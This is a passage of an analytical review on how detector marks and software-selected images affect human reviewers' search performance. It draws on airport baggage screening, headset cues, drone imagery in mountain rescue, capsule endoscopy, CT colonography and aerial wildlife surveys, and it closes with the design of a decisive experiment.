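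The circle is a disadvantage when it is in the wrong place. In a related experiment that Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan published in 2005, students searched gray X-ray images for knives. As Huegli and colleagues summarize it, direct cues helped the students, especially when they were reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the cue was on something else. The loss was larger than among the Swiss professionals, who may have benefited from their training and also had color images, in which prohibited items are easier to see. The cues differed too. The students' system was meant to find knives, so a mark elsewhere was evidence about where the knife was, while the explosives marks shown to the screeners gave no such information.

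A 2018 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues compared direct, indirect and adjustable cues in the same kind of task. Huegli and colleagues cite it as evidence that direct cues can improve performance. Telling people why the cues fail seems to add little. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 120 students searched bags with direct cues. Half of them first read that the software might mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking threat. Those who had read this took longer to answer but detected no more threats.

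### Accurate aids that helped little

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how an indirect cue changes the search. Forty-five novices saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then used the mouse to move a small window that uncovered the image piece by piece. Half of the images contained a gun or a knife. For half of the session, a green or red signal indicated whether the software had found a threat. The software gave eight false alarms and missed one threat in every 60 images, an accuracy of 85%.

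Participants were right on 86.3% of images with the software and 88.3% without it. The published averages imply that they found about 90% of the threats either way. The drop in accuracy came from harmless bags, which they judged correctly about 87% of the time without the software and about 83% with it.

Participants with the software also uncovered less of a harmless image before deciding that it contained no threat. One participant did not search the harmless images at all when the software was available. This matches the narrower search that Drew and colleagues and Du-Crow and colleagues recorded with medical-style images, and again it did not raise the overall miss rate. But each participant's trials included only two threats that the software had missed, both near the end of a block, so the experiment cannot show how many uncued targets people would miss by searching less.

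The software was less accurate than the participants, so copying its answers would have made them worse. They could still have gained from it by reporting a threat only when the signal was red and they had also found something themselves. If their errors were independent of the software's, they would have been right on about 92% of images. They would also have missed about 13% of the threats instead of 10%, so the rule that gives the most correct answers is not the safest for a search where misses are what matter.

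Time limits had a larger effect than the software. Participants with five seconds per image were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for those with ten seconds, mostly because they missed more threats. They did not rely more on the software than those with ten seconds. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments in which hurried participants did rely more on it used much tighter limits.

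People can also benefit too little from software that outperforms them. For example, the software marked 75% of the bombs inside electronics, but screeners working with it reported far fewer. Huegli and colleagues cite several experiments, including a simulated baggage task by Boskemper and colleagues, in which people ignored so many alarms from a highly reliable aid that they detected less than they could have. Even a detector with high recall brings little benefit to offset any harm to uncued targets if reviewers dismiss many of its correct marks.

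### Cues in a surrounding scene

An X-ray of a bag fits on one screen, but a person searching terrain has to choose where to turn. Headsets can guide that choice by displaying cues over the scene. Researchers have studied whether such cues lead people to report a wrongly cued object as the target, or to overlook an uncued target while attending to a correctly cued one.

Military researchers were concerned about the second error in the 1990s. In an experiment that Yeh, Wickens and Seagull published in 1999, people searched a virtual scene that spanned 270 degrees around them. For half of the targets, an arrow in the headset pointed toward the target and turned into a reticle once the target was in view. Sometimes the scene also contained an uncued nuclear device, which was more important than the other targets. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) report in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes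 Too-Compelling Support* that headset cues in this experiment and a later one made people less likely to detect uncued, high-priority threats, an effect they call attentional tunneling.

In the later experiment, soldiers had cues that were right 85% of the time, shown either in the headset or on a hand-held display. The headset cue helped more when it was right and impaired performance more when it pointed to something that was not a target.

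Warden and colleagues then studied wrong cues directly. Their 56 students sat in front of 48 toy-brick objects spread around half of a room. Before each trial, the students looked at a picture of one object for five seconds. They then searched for it either unaided or with one of three cues in a headset: an arrow that always pointed at the object, a small map with the object highlighted, or a picture of the object that stayed in view.

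For half of the students, the cues were always right. For the others, two of every 12 cues led to a lookalike, and the object they had studied was not in the room. They could report this by choosing a blue block that meant "not present".

| Students with imperfect cues | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the object | 80% | 43% |

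Unaided students were correct 65% of the time. When the cue was wrong, the map gave nearly the same result as the arrow. Warden and colleagues suggest that the picture did less harm because students had to compare it with each candidate and so could notice when the object did not match. That checking took time, and students with the picture were slower than those with no cue.

Even so, the arrow was slightly better overall. With ten right cues and two wrong ones, students using the arrow were correct on about 76% of trials, compared with about 74% for those using the picture. If accuracy after right and wrong cues stayed the same, the picture would do better once more than about 23% of the cues were wrong. But people might check an arrow more carefully if it were wrong that often, so the real threshold could be higher.

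The wrong-cue trials contained no target, so these students could not miss an uncued one. They erred by accepting the lookalike, much as a searcher might report a marked rock as a missing person. That error does not in itself show that anyone would miss a person elsewhere in the photograph.

In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) tested both errors in three experiments, which used a desktop screen, a headset, and a virtual environment that people moved through. Participants looked for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected but more important target that was never cued. Correct cues made the search for the routine target faster and more accurate. Wrong cues greatly increased errors in all three experiments.

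The evidence for tunneling was much weaker than the evidence for harm from following a wrong cue. In each experiment, participants missed the important target somewhat more often when the routine target had a cue, but the difference was never statistically significant. It was still not significant when Warden combined the data from about 120 participants (p = 0.14). The confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more. An increase of several points is therefore possible, and would matter in a search for a missing person, but these experiments did not establish one.

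### A person-detector and a dropped rucksack

The Swiss result with knives is the closest parallel to a problem in search imagery. A detector trained to find people might mark a person-shaped rock when the missing hiker's rucksack is elsewhere in the same frame. The reviewer enlarges the rock, sees what it is and goes on to the next frame. If reviewers behave like the screeners, they will miss more rucksacks in such frames than they would without the mark, even when they correctly reject the mark.

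The total loss would depend on how many frames have false marks. In the invented exercise with 20 volunteers, 22% of the frames had one. If a rucksack is equally likely to be in any frame, the rough 16-point loss from the knife experiment would mean about 3.5 more misses per hundred rucksacks. With a detector that marks rocks in half of the frames, it would mean about 8 more. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Screeners are professionals who look for knives every day, whereas a volunteer may have no clear idea of what a rucksack looks like from a drone. Reviewers who see false marks everywhere may also learn to dismiss them quickly and lose less time.

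Screeners with explosives software were as good at finding guns and knives in unmarked images as screeners without it. That is encouraging for a team whose reviewers open every frame and know that the program detects only people. Reviewers who think it detects anything unusual might assume an unmarked frame is empty. Under flagged-only review, nobody would see a rucksack in an unmarked frame. Airports that adopt alarm-only screening face the same limit, because the product that Bielby describes flags only prohibited items on a defined list.

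The airport remedy is hard to apply to search imagery. Checkpoint staff can open a marked bag, but a search team that sent people to every marked rock would soon run out of searchers. Reviewers therefore have to judge the marks on the screen, which Huegli and colleagues advise against.

A rucksack is also most valuable as a clue when no photograph shows the person. Unless other people are in the area, every mark from a person-detector is then a false alarm, and the frame with the rucksack has either a mark in the wrong place or no mark.

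## Mountain rescuers reviewing drone images with and without an algorithm

The Croatian experiment by Gotovac and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of marks in search imagery. Rescuers reviewed drone photographs of staged searches, some with boxes drawn by a person detector and some without. The detector missed three of the people in the photographs. With boxes, the rescuers worked faster and found more people in total, but they were less likely to find at least two of the three people who had no box.

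### The staged searches

The research team staged 36 searches, using records of how real people get lost. For each search, the team chose a type of missing person, then a location, a pose and clothes to match. In those records, for example, people with dementia often get stuck in bushes while wearing dark clothes, and injured hunters usually wear camouflage. Each volunteer carried a GPS locator, so the researchers knew where everyone was. A drone photographed the area from a height of 50 meters, and neighboring frames overlapped by 40%.

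For the experiment, the team chose four of these missions, all from parts of Herzegovina where rescuers are often needed. The table shows how the algorithm and the reviewers did on each.

| Mission | Frames | People | People marked | False marks | Found with marks | Found without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goranci | 47 | 5 | 5 | 84 | 84% | about 68% (estimate) |
| Jastrebinka | 52 | 5 | 5 | 73 | 83% | about 68% (estimate) |
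| Popovo polje | 54 | 11 | 10 | 95 | 72% | 54% |
| Stolac | 50 | 10 | 8 | 118 | 63% | 76% |

The two estimates are what the overall unaided average of 66% implies for Goranci and Jastrebinka, given the results for the other two missions.

Forty-eight people took part, according to the results section (the article's conclusion gives 49). They ranged from ordinary members of the rescue service to qualified search experts. Each inspected two missions with boxes and two without, in varying combinations, and double-clicked wherever they thought they saw a person. Nobody saw the same mission both ways, so comparing Stolac with and without boxes means comparing two groups of reviewers, with about 24 people in each if the combinations were evenly spread.

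The design has several strengths. The reviewers were the kind of people who do this work, a real detector had missed the uncued people in the images, and both groups saw the same frames. Reviewers also had to point to the person, as the Swiss baggage screeners had to click on the threat.

But the algorithm placed 370 false marks on 203 frames, nearly two per frame. If these fell at random, about five frames in six had at least one. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people overlook someone when there are marks elsewhere in the frame. It provides little evidence about frames with no marks.

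### More people found, in less time

| | Reviewers with marks | Reviewers without marks | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people found | 72% | 66% | 90% |
| Share of reports or marks that were right | 46% | 53% | 7% |
| Average time per mission | 1,110 seconds | 1,495 seconds | |

The algorithm's marks cut the average time per photograph from about 29 seconds to 22. At those speeds, one reviewer would need about 12 hours to check a day's 2,000 photographs with marks, and about 16 hours without them.

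The gain in recall came with more false reports. The article contradicts itself here, because its conclusion says marks improved both precision and recall. The precision figures of 46% and 53% are probably correct, since the discussion also says that people made fewer mistakes without marks. If these averages hold for all 31 people, marks led reviewers to find about two more people and make about eight more false reports. If a search manager sent a team to every reported spot, the teams would make roughly four extra trips for each additional person found.

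Gotovac and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm does better than the average searcher, since it marked 90% of the people. This comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is because it leaves out false marks. The algorithm placed about 13 false marks for every correct one, while reviewers who saw its marks made roughly one false report for every correct one. No rescue team could visit all 398 marked spots, so someone has to judge them first, and the search depends on what that person reports.

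The averages leave out reviewers with extreme results. The researchers explain that some results were much lower than they expected, perhaps because some participants did not inspect the images carefully. Excluding such results is common practice, but it could hide part of what the experiment set out to measure, because a reviewer who glances only at the boxes may look careless in the data and is also the clearest case of over-reliance.

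Reviewers who spent longer on the images didn't reliably find more people. Some who saw the algorithm's marks found everyone in a fairly short time, while others took a long time and found less than 20%. Hurrying might still make a given reviewer miss more people, because skilled reviewers may be both quicker and better, which would hide the effect. The qualified experts found far more people than the average member did.

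### The people without a box

The algorithm missed one person at Popovo polje and two at Stolac. Its misses included people who were partly hidden and someone in gray clothes and black trousers who blended in with the ground.

To understand the poor results at Stolac, Gotovac and colleagues examined the frames in which reviewers with marks had done worst. Those reviewers were least likely to find the two people the algorithm had not marked, and reviewers without marks found each of them much more often. One of the two was in the same frame as a person the algorithm had marked. Of the reviewers who saw that frame with marks, 19% found the unmarked person, compared with 44% of those who saw it without marks. The researchers think reviewers concentrated on the boxes and paid too little attention to the rest of the image. As evidence, they report that reviewers without marks spent up to three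 times as long on these difficult frames.

The fall of 25 percentage points is close to the 32-point fall among the British radiologists tested by Taib and colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence. With 24 reviewers in each group, the percentages would correspond to about five reviewers finding the uncued person with marks and about 11 without. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 50 points.

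The way the researchers chose the frames also exaggerates the contrast. Even if marks had no effect, reviewers with marks would by chance do unusually badly on some people, and reviewers without marks would usually do better on those same people. Picking out the worst results with marks would therefore make marks look harmful. The same problem affects the article's evidence in favor of marks. At Popovo polje, the researchers picked the frames in which reviewers without marks had done worst, including one with a person whom only 12% of them found. The algorithm had marked everyone in those frames. People in black or white clothes were lying in the open there, easy for the software to detect but hard for reviewers to tell from shadows and stones.

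A fairer comparison would include all 31 people and group them by whether the algorithm marked them rather than by how well reviewers did. The researchers recorded every tag, so they could still make this comparison.

The 19% result is also hard to interpret because the uncued person shared the frame with someone else. Gotovac and colleagues noticed that when a frame contained two people, reviewers often reported just one, even when the algorithm had marked both. They suggest that reviewers wrongly assumed there was only one person to find. This resembles the "satisfaction of search" that radiologists describe. The marks may have contributed to these misses indirectly, by helping more reviewers find the first person and then stop looking. If so, the result may overstate the danger of using marks when only one person is missing.

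Trust in the algorithm is a less likely explanation, because reviewers who saw 13 false boxes for every correct one had little reason to believe it had found everyone. They may instead have treated the boxes as a list of places to check and moved on after the last one. That would explain why they worked faster despite having so many boxes to reject.

As an illustration only, suppose that marks lowered the find rate for all three uncued people from 44% to 19%, as they did for the one with published figures. The overall results then imply that marks raised the find rate for cued people from about 68% to 78%. By the break-even formula given earlier, the detector would need a recall of about 73% to break even. This algorithm's recall was 90%, but a team could not assume that it would stay that high on unfamiliar terrain.

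### Opposite results at Stolac and Popovo polje

At Stolac, reviewers found 63% of the people when the images had marks and 76% when they didn't. Gotovac and colleagues attribute the lower rate with marks to reviewers neglecting unmarked areas. But at Popovo polje, reviewers found 72% with marks and 54% without. Each comparison uses the same frames with and without marks, so terrain cannot explain the differences. Comparing Goranci with marks (84%) to Stolac without them (76%) would confuse the effect of the marks with differences in difficulty between the missions.

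Neglect of uncued people probably accounts for only part of the loss at Stolac. Reviewers there found an average of 6.3 of the ten people when the images were marked and 7.6 when they were not, a difference of 1.3. Figures are published for one of the two uncued people, who accounts for 0.25 of that difference. If the other was affected equally, the two account for 0.5. They could account for nearly all of it only if almost every reviewer without marks found the second person and almost no reviewer with marks did. That is unlikely, because this person was hard enough to detect that the algorithm missed them.

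Most of the loss therefore probably came from the eight people whom the algorithm *had* marked. If we assume equal effects, reviewers found about 74% of those eight with marks and 84% without. A box around a person should not make that person harder to find, so something else must have caused the loss.

The false marks may have worn reviewers down. Stolac had more of them than any other mission, about 2.4 per frame compared with 1.4 at Jastrebinka. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, radiologists also did worse when software gave them more false marks. Reviewers who reject box after box may start rejecting them too quickly, including some that contain a person.

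The group that saw Stolac with marks may also have been less skilled. Gotovac and colleagues did not expect the high unaided result there, because experts had rated Stolac the hardest of the four missions. Marks cannot explain why people without them did so well, but individual results varied so much that a few better-qualified searchers in the unaided group could. If that happened, some of the gap between 19% and 44% also reflects the searchers' skill, because both figures come from these two groups.

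Luck in the grouping could equally have inflated the benefit at Popovo polje, where marks seem to have helped reviewers find about two more of the 11 people. The results from Goranci and Jastrebinka are easier to interpret because the algorithm marked all ten people there, so reviewers had no unmarked people to overlook. Marks appear to have raised the find rate at these sites by about 15 percentage points.

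### Marked people whom reviewers did not report

Reviewers who saw the algorithm's marks missed more marked people than unmarked ones because there were many more marked people. Even at Goranci and Jastrebinka, where everyone was marked, they missed about one person in six. Across all four missions, they found 72% of the people. Even if they missed all three unmarked people, they must also have missed at least a fifth of the marked ones.

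Under the same assumption as in the illustration above, an average reviewer with marks would have missed about 8.6 of the 31 people, including 6.2 whom the software had boxed and 2.4 whom it had not. Without marks, the reviewer would still have missed about 1.7 of the three uncued people, so the marks added less than one miss in that group. In this experiment, helping reviewers judge the boxes correctly could therefore have found more people than stopping them from relying on the boxes.

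Some of these people were easy to overlook even with boxes around them. One lay at the edge of a frame, and only half of the reviewers who were shown the boxes reported that person. Gotovac and colleagues suggest that reviewers naturally concentrate on the center of an image and can miss a box at its border. In other cases, reviewers may have mistaken the person in the box for a stone or a shadow.

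The rescuers were good at rejecting false marks. Even if all of their roughly 26 false reports had been on marked spots, they would have accepted only 7% of the 370 false marks. But the habit of dismissing nearly every mark makes it easier to dismiss a correct one. The radiologists tested by Nishikawa and colleagues had a similar problem.

### Other experiments with search imagery

An earlier American study also found that marks help people find more. Morse, Thornton and Goodrich (2012), in *Color anomaly detection and suggestion for wilderness search and rescue*, added highlights to aerial search video. Their program modeled the natural colors in the scene and marked objects that didn't fit, such as a piece of clothing on a hillside. It did not look for people. *Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Thornton, 2010) describes the user study, in which participants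 looked for relevant objects in a simulated search.

Participants detected significantly more targets with the highlights, even though the detector was imperfect, and their false alarms did not increase significantly. They said the highlights made the task easier, but they did worse on a simultaneous second task. Morse and colleagues say the highlights shift part of the work from scanning the video to checking suggestions, and checking evidently takes attention too. They recommend limiting other duties while people review video this way.

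A color detector like this could mark the rucksack that a person-detector ignores, if its color stands out, but it could also miss a person in gray clothes. The rise in total detection does not show whether reviewers found more or fewer of the objects without a highlight. Kneusel and Mozer's *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search* tested a different display on satellite images, with highlighting that varied in strength.

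In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) used eye tracking with 13 people playing a search and rescue computer game, which did not involve photographs. Players moved through rooms, avoided fire and rescued victims shown as T shapes. In two of three 15-minute trials, they could press a key to get advice from a language model, such as which way to go next, and to see the victims' health for five seconds.

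The advice helped players rescue more victims per step and score more points, but it did not significantly increase the number they saved. Players also spent less time looking at the game and more at the chat window. This shift was smaller among players the researchers classed as experts, who kept scanning the game and apparently checked the advice against it.

These "experts" were participants classified by their scores on two laboratory tests of attention and visual search, not experienced rescuers. The study left the effects of wrong advice from the software to future work, so it included nothing equivalent to the software missing a person. But it shows that help from software can draw people's eyes away from the scene they are searching, as marks did in several of the mammography and baggage experiments.

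*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) examines how to deliver alerts from several drones to one operator. When a drone detects a possible target with high confidence, it stops and waits for the operator's decision. When confidence is lower, it keeps scanning around the object and sends an alert that expires if the operator is too busy to look. If confidence does not rise, the drone drops the detection. This saves attention, but an operator who mainly responds to alerts has little chance to correct the detector's misses.

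No known published experiment repeats the Croatian comparison by having rescuers search the same drone photographs with and without marks and reporting separate results for the people the detector missed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A repeat would need many more uncued people. In the Croatian experiment, about 24 reviewers in each condition looked at three of them, giving 72 judgments per condition. Even if those judgments were independent, an experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting harm only if marks lowered the find rate by about 22 percentage points or more. Detecting a fall from 45% to 35% would take about 370 independent judgments per condition, for example from 48 reviewers who each judged eight uncued people with marks and eight others without. In practice it would take more, because judgments by the same reviewer tend to be similar, as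 do judgments of the same hidden person. Adding reviewers would not make up for having only three people to find, because three can't represent all the ways a person can be hard to see.

Uncued people may also be much more common in real searches than in the experiment, where only one in ten had no box. *AegisBench* (2026) reports that low light reduced recall to zero for three types of detector on the Croatian group's image collection. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) concludes that detection from color images rarely finds people who are still or partly hidden, as an injured person may well be.

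The experiment should include two kinds of uncued person. Some should be people a real detector missed, whom a rescue team would have to find unaided. Others should be people the detector marked, but whose boxes the experimenters remove for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. Moher and colleagues did something similar with their circles. Because both halves would see the same person in the same photograph, any difference between them would be due to the missing box. Another group should review every frame without marks, to show whether the software helps overall.

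*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) could help researchers choose people who are about equally hard to find. In that study, online participants searched about 5,000 drone images, without software, for actors who were photographed from 10 to 90 meters away and hidden to different degrees. Participants found fewer of the actors when they were farther away or more hidden. The exact find rates would not apply to a rescue, because participants knew that every image contained a person.

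The same study offers a simple way to track how people search. Participants moved a magnifying glass over the image, and the software recorded where they held it and for how long. In a test of marks, these records could help distinguish reviewers who never examined the uncued person from those who looked but mistook the person for a rock. The first group might need a better search routine, and the second more practice recognizing people from the air.

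A Norwegian field trial is a good model for producing the imagery. In *Beyond Platform Type*, Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues (2026) tested 12 professional helicopter and drone crews on 48 flights over three areas with different vegetation. Volunteers lay or sat at known positions, which changed before a crew flew over the same area again, and the crews did not know how many people to look for. Drone crews found on average 96% of the people in medium vegetation but 73% in dense forest. One drone team had an extra member running a person-detector, but Nilsen and colleagues left this out of their statistical analysis because one team was too few. In a repeat of the trial, several crews could fly with and without the detector in random order. Because every volunteer's position would be known, video recorded during the flights could also be used to test other reviewers.

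Low prevalence is the hardest condition to reproduce. If a detector marks 80% of people, a reviewer must see about 40 people to encounter eight uncued ones. With one person in every hundred frames, that means reviewing 4,000 frames, which would take about 24 hours at the Croatian reviewers' pace with marks. The researchers could instead recruit several hundred reviewers who each see only one or two uncued people. Or they could add staged photographs to ordinary practice sessions over several months, much as Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a hospital's caseload. They could not safely do this during a live search, because a report of a staged person could send a ground team to look for someone who isn't there.

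Experiments should also vary the detector's precision. Rescuers who see 13 false boxes for every correct one quickly learn that the software is unreliable, so the Croatian results cannot show how they would search with a detector that was nearly always right.

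## Fields where people review only what software selects

The Croatian reviewers could open every frame, so their results do not show how many more people a team would miss by opening only the flagged ones. Researchers have measured the effect of this restriction in two medical fields and in wildlife surveys. In most of these comparisons, reviewers found at least as many targets in the software's selection as in the full set of images, and took much less time.

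### Capsule endoscopy

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the small bowel as it passes through. The recording runs for 8 to 10 hours, and a doctor usually needs one to two hours to read it. *Gastroenterologist-Level Identification of Small-Bowel Diseases and Normal Variants by Capsule Endoscopy* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier programs that shortened these videos. Results from one disagreed with ordinary reading in 28% of cases, and doctors using another found only 79% of the relevant lesions.

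Ding and colleagues tested a neural network on recordings from 5,000 patients. Twenty gastroenterologists read the recordings in full and also read only the frames the network flagged as abnormal, on average 578 out of 22,654. Reading time fell from 97 minutes to 6. Of 4,206 abnormalities, the doctors missed 972 when they read everything and 4 when they read the selection. About two thirds of that gain came from harmless variations in the bowel. For clinically significant lesions, the detection rate rose from 88% to 99.9%.

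In *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024) report a later prospective trial of the same software in 133 patients at 14 European centers. An expert at the patient's own center watched the whole video. An expert at another center, who did not know the first result, then watched only the frames the software had kept, with a blue box around each suspected lesion. The software cut the average video from 28,810 frames to 1,199, and the time to read the small bowel fell from 33.7 minutes to 3.8.

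Experts who saw the full videos found 236 of 364 lesions (65%), and those who saw the short versions found 320 (88%). The software had kept frames of 362 lesions, so of the 44 missed in the short versions, 42 had appeared on screen and two had been cut by the software.

The advantage was smaller for the lesions most likely to bleed. Readers found 108 of 123 in the short videos and 98 in the full ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the less serious lesions were red spots, which doctors now consider clinically irrelevant.

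Later results vary. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, cites an international study by Saraiva and colleagues in which detection rose from 76% to 96% and reading took 203 seconds per examination. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a study of 242 patients at two British centers, reading time halved with AI, but sensitivity was about the same with it (95.3%) as without it (96.5%). Readers already found nearly everything without AI, so it could improve sensitivity only a little.

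*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that the share of 1,550 lesions detected rose from 86% to 99% with software that drew boxes on the video. Reading time fell only from 17.9 minutes to 13.7, so the readers probably still watched most of the recording, which would make the setup closer to concurrent review.

Some of the extra findings may be false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports pooled figures in which AI raised sensitivity from 86% to 92% but lowered specificity from almost 100% to 54%. The effect on patients' outcomes has not been measured, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*.

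### Unmarked polyps in colon scans

CT colonography uses X-ray scans to look for polyps, which are growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Radiologists have tested CAD as a "first reader", inspecting only the places it marks. Most patients in these studies also had a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera. The researchers could therefore count polyps that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

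AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD-first scheme speeds virtual colonoscopy reads* (2012) describes Mang and colleagues' study of 616 patients. The software marked a polyp in 86 of the 89 patients who had one at least 6 mm across. A radiologist who looked only at the marks took about three minutes per patient and identified 75 of the 89. Of the other 14, the software missed three and the radiologist rejected correct marks in 11, often because the polyp was flat and hard to recognize.

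In *CT colonography*, Iussich, Correale and colleagues (2013) had three radiologists read 155 scans in full and, in a separate session, with CAD as first reader. In that session, they checked the software's marks and then looked quickly through the rest of the scan. The radiologists identified 74% of patients with polyps or larger masses by full reading and 77% from the marks alone, and the quick look identified no additional patients.

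The software left eight of the 79 polyps unmarked, and no radiologist found any of them during the quick look. Iussich and colleagues argue that this matters little, because such polyps are also hard to find without software. With CAD, most of the radiologists missed 28 polyps, 20 of which the software had correctly marked.

A larger study, *Computer-Aided Detection for Computed Tomographic Colonography Screening* (2014), gave a less reassuring result. Iussich, Correale and colleagues compared several ways of reading scans from 182 people with positive stool tests. Of these, 93 had a cancer or a potentially precancerous polyp of at least 6 mm.

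| How the radiologist read the scan | Patients identified (of 93) | Cancers found (of 13) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scan, no marks | 74 | 13 | 318 seconds |
| Marked places only | 79 | 11 | 261 seconds |
| Marked places, then a quick look at the rest | 83 | 13 | 378 seconds |
| Whole scan, then the marks | 80 | 13 | 496 seconds |

Radiologists identified slightly more patients by reading only the marks than by reading the whole scan, though the difference could be due to chance. But with the marks alone, they would have missed two cancers that they found every time they looked at the whole scan. One patient identified only through the quick look had a cancer 33 mm across. Programs built to find small polyps can fail on large masses, and *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, the protocol for a later trial, gives this as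 the reason for adding a quick look.

Some of the targets that software overlooks are therefore not hard for people to see. The quick look raised the number of lesions found from 110 to 119. The software had left 24 lesions unmarked, seven of which were invisible on the scan even in hindsight. If all nine extra lesions were unmarked, the radiologists found about half of the 17 that were visible. They may have done better than in the 2013 study because they spent about twice as long on the quick look. In 2013 they had also been looking mainly for masses, all of which the software had already marked.

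The radiologists in the 2014 study may have done the full reading less carefully than usual because they knew that marks would follow. Iussich and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge could have affected the radiologists' first search.

### Aerial photographs of wildlife

Wildlife surveys produce the images most like a rescue team's, because the targets are small, the background is natural terrain, and most photographs are empty. *Surveying wildlife and livestock in Uganda with aerial cameras* (2023) describes a survey in which a light aircraft photographed the ground every two seconds and four analysts spent six weeks counting the animals in 37,000 photographs. The researchers then trained a detector on some of these photographs and tested it on 6,027 others, fewer than 10% of which contained animals.

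The detector correctly marked 4,486 photographs as empty, which would have saved the analysts 74% of the work. It found 98.2% of the animals that the analysts had counted, and at least 95% for almost every species, with the warthog as the main exception.

No one repeated the count using only the selected photographs, so the 98.2% measures the detector alone, not a team using it. It may also be too high, because the researchers knew how many animals were in each test photograph but not where they were, so a false mark could have offset a missed animal. In another set of photographs, where they knew each animal's position, recall was 85%. That figure may be too low for this purpose, because an animal counted as missed if the detector gave it the wrong species.

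*Will artificial intelligence revolutionize aerial surveys?* (Delplanque, Linchant and colleagues, 2024) describes an actual survey, of Comoé National Park in Ivory Coast, in which software selected the images for human review. A detector searched 190,686 photographs and cut out a small square around each possible animal. A person sorted the squares, then opened the full photograph behind each confirmed animal and searched it for others. Photographs without a confirmed detection did not get this second search, even if they contained animals.

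The human work took 111 hours. Delplanque and colleagues cite manual review rates of 30 photographs an hour for surveys like this one and nearly 150 for simpler ones. At those rates, reviewing all 148,239 photographs taken along the survey lines would have taken about 1,000 to 4,900 hours, so software selection saved roughly 90% to 98% of the work.

They compared the result with counts by observers in the same aircraft. The photographs gave higher estimates for warthogs and kob, a medium-sized antelope, and similar estimates for the other main species. Nobody searched all the photographs by eye, so the comparison does not show how many visible animals the selection missed.

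The loss can be much larger. *Towards Adaptable and Deployable Wildlife Detection from Aerial Imagery* describes a survey of eider ducks in Arctic Canada in which a system that combined a detector with expert feedback reduced labeling time by 87% but had a recall of only 78%.

### Targets that nobody found

To measure recall, researchers need a list of the real targets, called a reference standard. If they build the list from what the reviewers found, it leaves out every target that both methods missed.

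Ding and colleagues did not re-examine cases in which the full reading and the selected frames led to the same diagnosis, even if both readings had found nothing. They acknowledge an underlying miss rate that they could not assess.

Spada and colleagues had a board of experts review all the videos, a seemingly more independent check, but the board added no lesion that both readings had missed. The 364 lesions they report consist of 192 that both readings found, 128 that only readers of the short videos found and 44 that only readers of the full videos found. Either the two readings together had found every lesion, or the board mainly judged what the readers had reported.

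A list of this kind also favors the software, because a lesion that the full reading overlooked could be listed only if the software had kept a frame showing it. A fairer estimate of detector recall uses only the 236 lesions that full readers found. The software kept 234 of those, or 99.2%, which is still very high. The doctors in Ding's study missed only four of the 3,234 abnormalities that full reading had found.

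Nobody knows how well the software did on lesions that full readers overlooked. If it kept only 80% of them, there would be at least 32 more lesions that neither reading found. Detection would then fall from 88% to about 81% for the short videos and from 65% to 60% for the full ones. The short videos would still be better, because these extra lesions lower both rates in the same proportion. The studies are therefore more reliable for comparing the two methods than for measuring how much each one misses.

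The Ugandan survey used the analysts' earlier counts as its reference standard. Those counts are the right standard for measuring what a team would lose by giving up full review, but they exclude animals that the analysts overlooked. If the detector had found one of those animals, the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm.

Colonoscopy is a stronger standard because it does not depend on the scan, although in the 2014 study it initially missed two polyps that the scan had shown. Staged searches are an even stronger standard because the researchers know where they placed each volunteer.

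### Why a selection can beat the full set

People often miss many targets even when they review everything. The expert readers in Spada's trial missed about a third of the lesions in full videos. Aerial observers can do much worse. According to the Ugandan study, observers in an aircraft estimated that one national park had 600 oribi, a small antelope, while a photographic survey the following year produced an estimate of 12,000.

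With fewer frames, people can also look at each one for longer. Spada's readers watched full videos at 10 frames per second and the software's selections at 2 to 5, so each selected frame stayed on the screen two to five times as long. Some of the benefit may have come from the slower speed. The trial compared selection with full review as doctors normally do it and didn't test full review at the slower speed, which would have taken hours.

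People can find more targets overall even when software discards a considerable share of them, if they detect enough of those that remain. Spada's readers found about 88% of the lesions that the software showed them. At that rate, the software could have discarded about 27% of all lesions before readers of the short videos found fewer than readers of the full ones. Readers of the full videos found 80% of the lesions most likely to bleed, so the software could have discarded only about 10% of those.

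Software also gets several chances to detect many targets. The network that Ding and colleagues tested recognized about 95% of abnormal frames, but it keeps a lesion from the doctor only if it rejects every frame that shows it. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* similarly notes that in live colonoscopy, the software may need to flag a polyp only once to draw the doctor's attention to it.

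Overlapping aerial photographs offer the same advantage. Ecologists usually treat the overlap as a problem because they could count an animal twice, as *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting* (2026) explains. The Ugandan test used alternate photographs, which did not overlap, so its 98.2% does not include the benefit of repeated views.

### One still, partly hidden person

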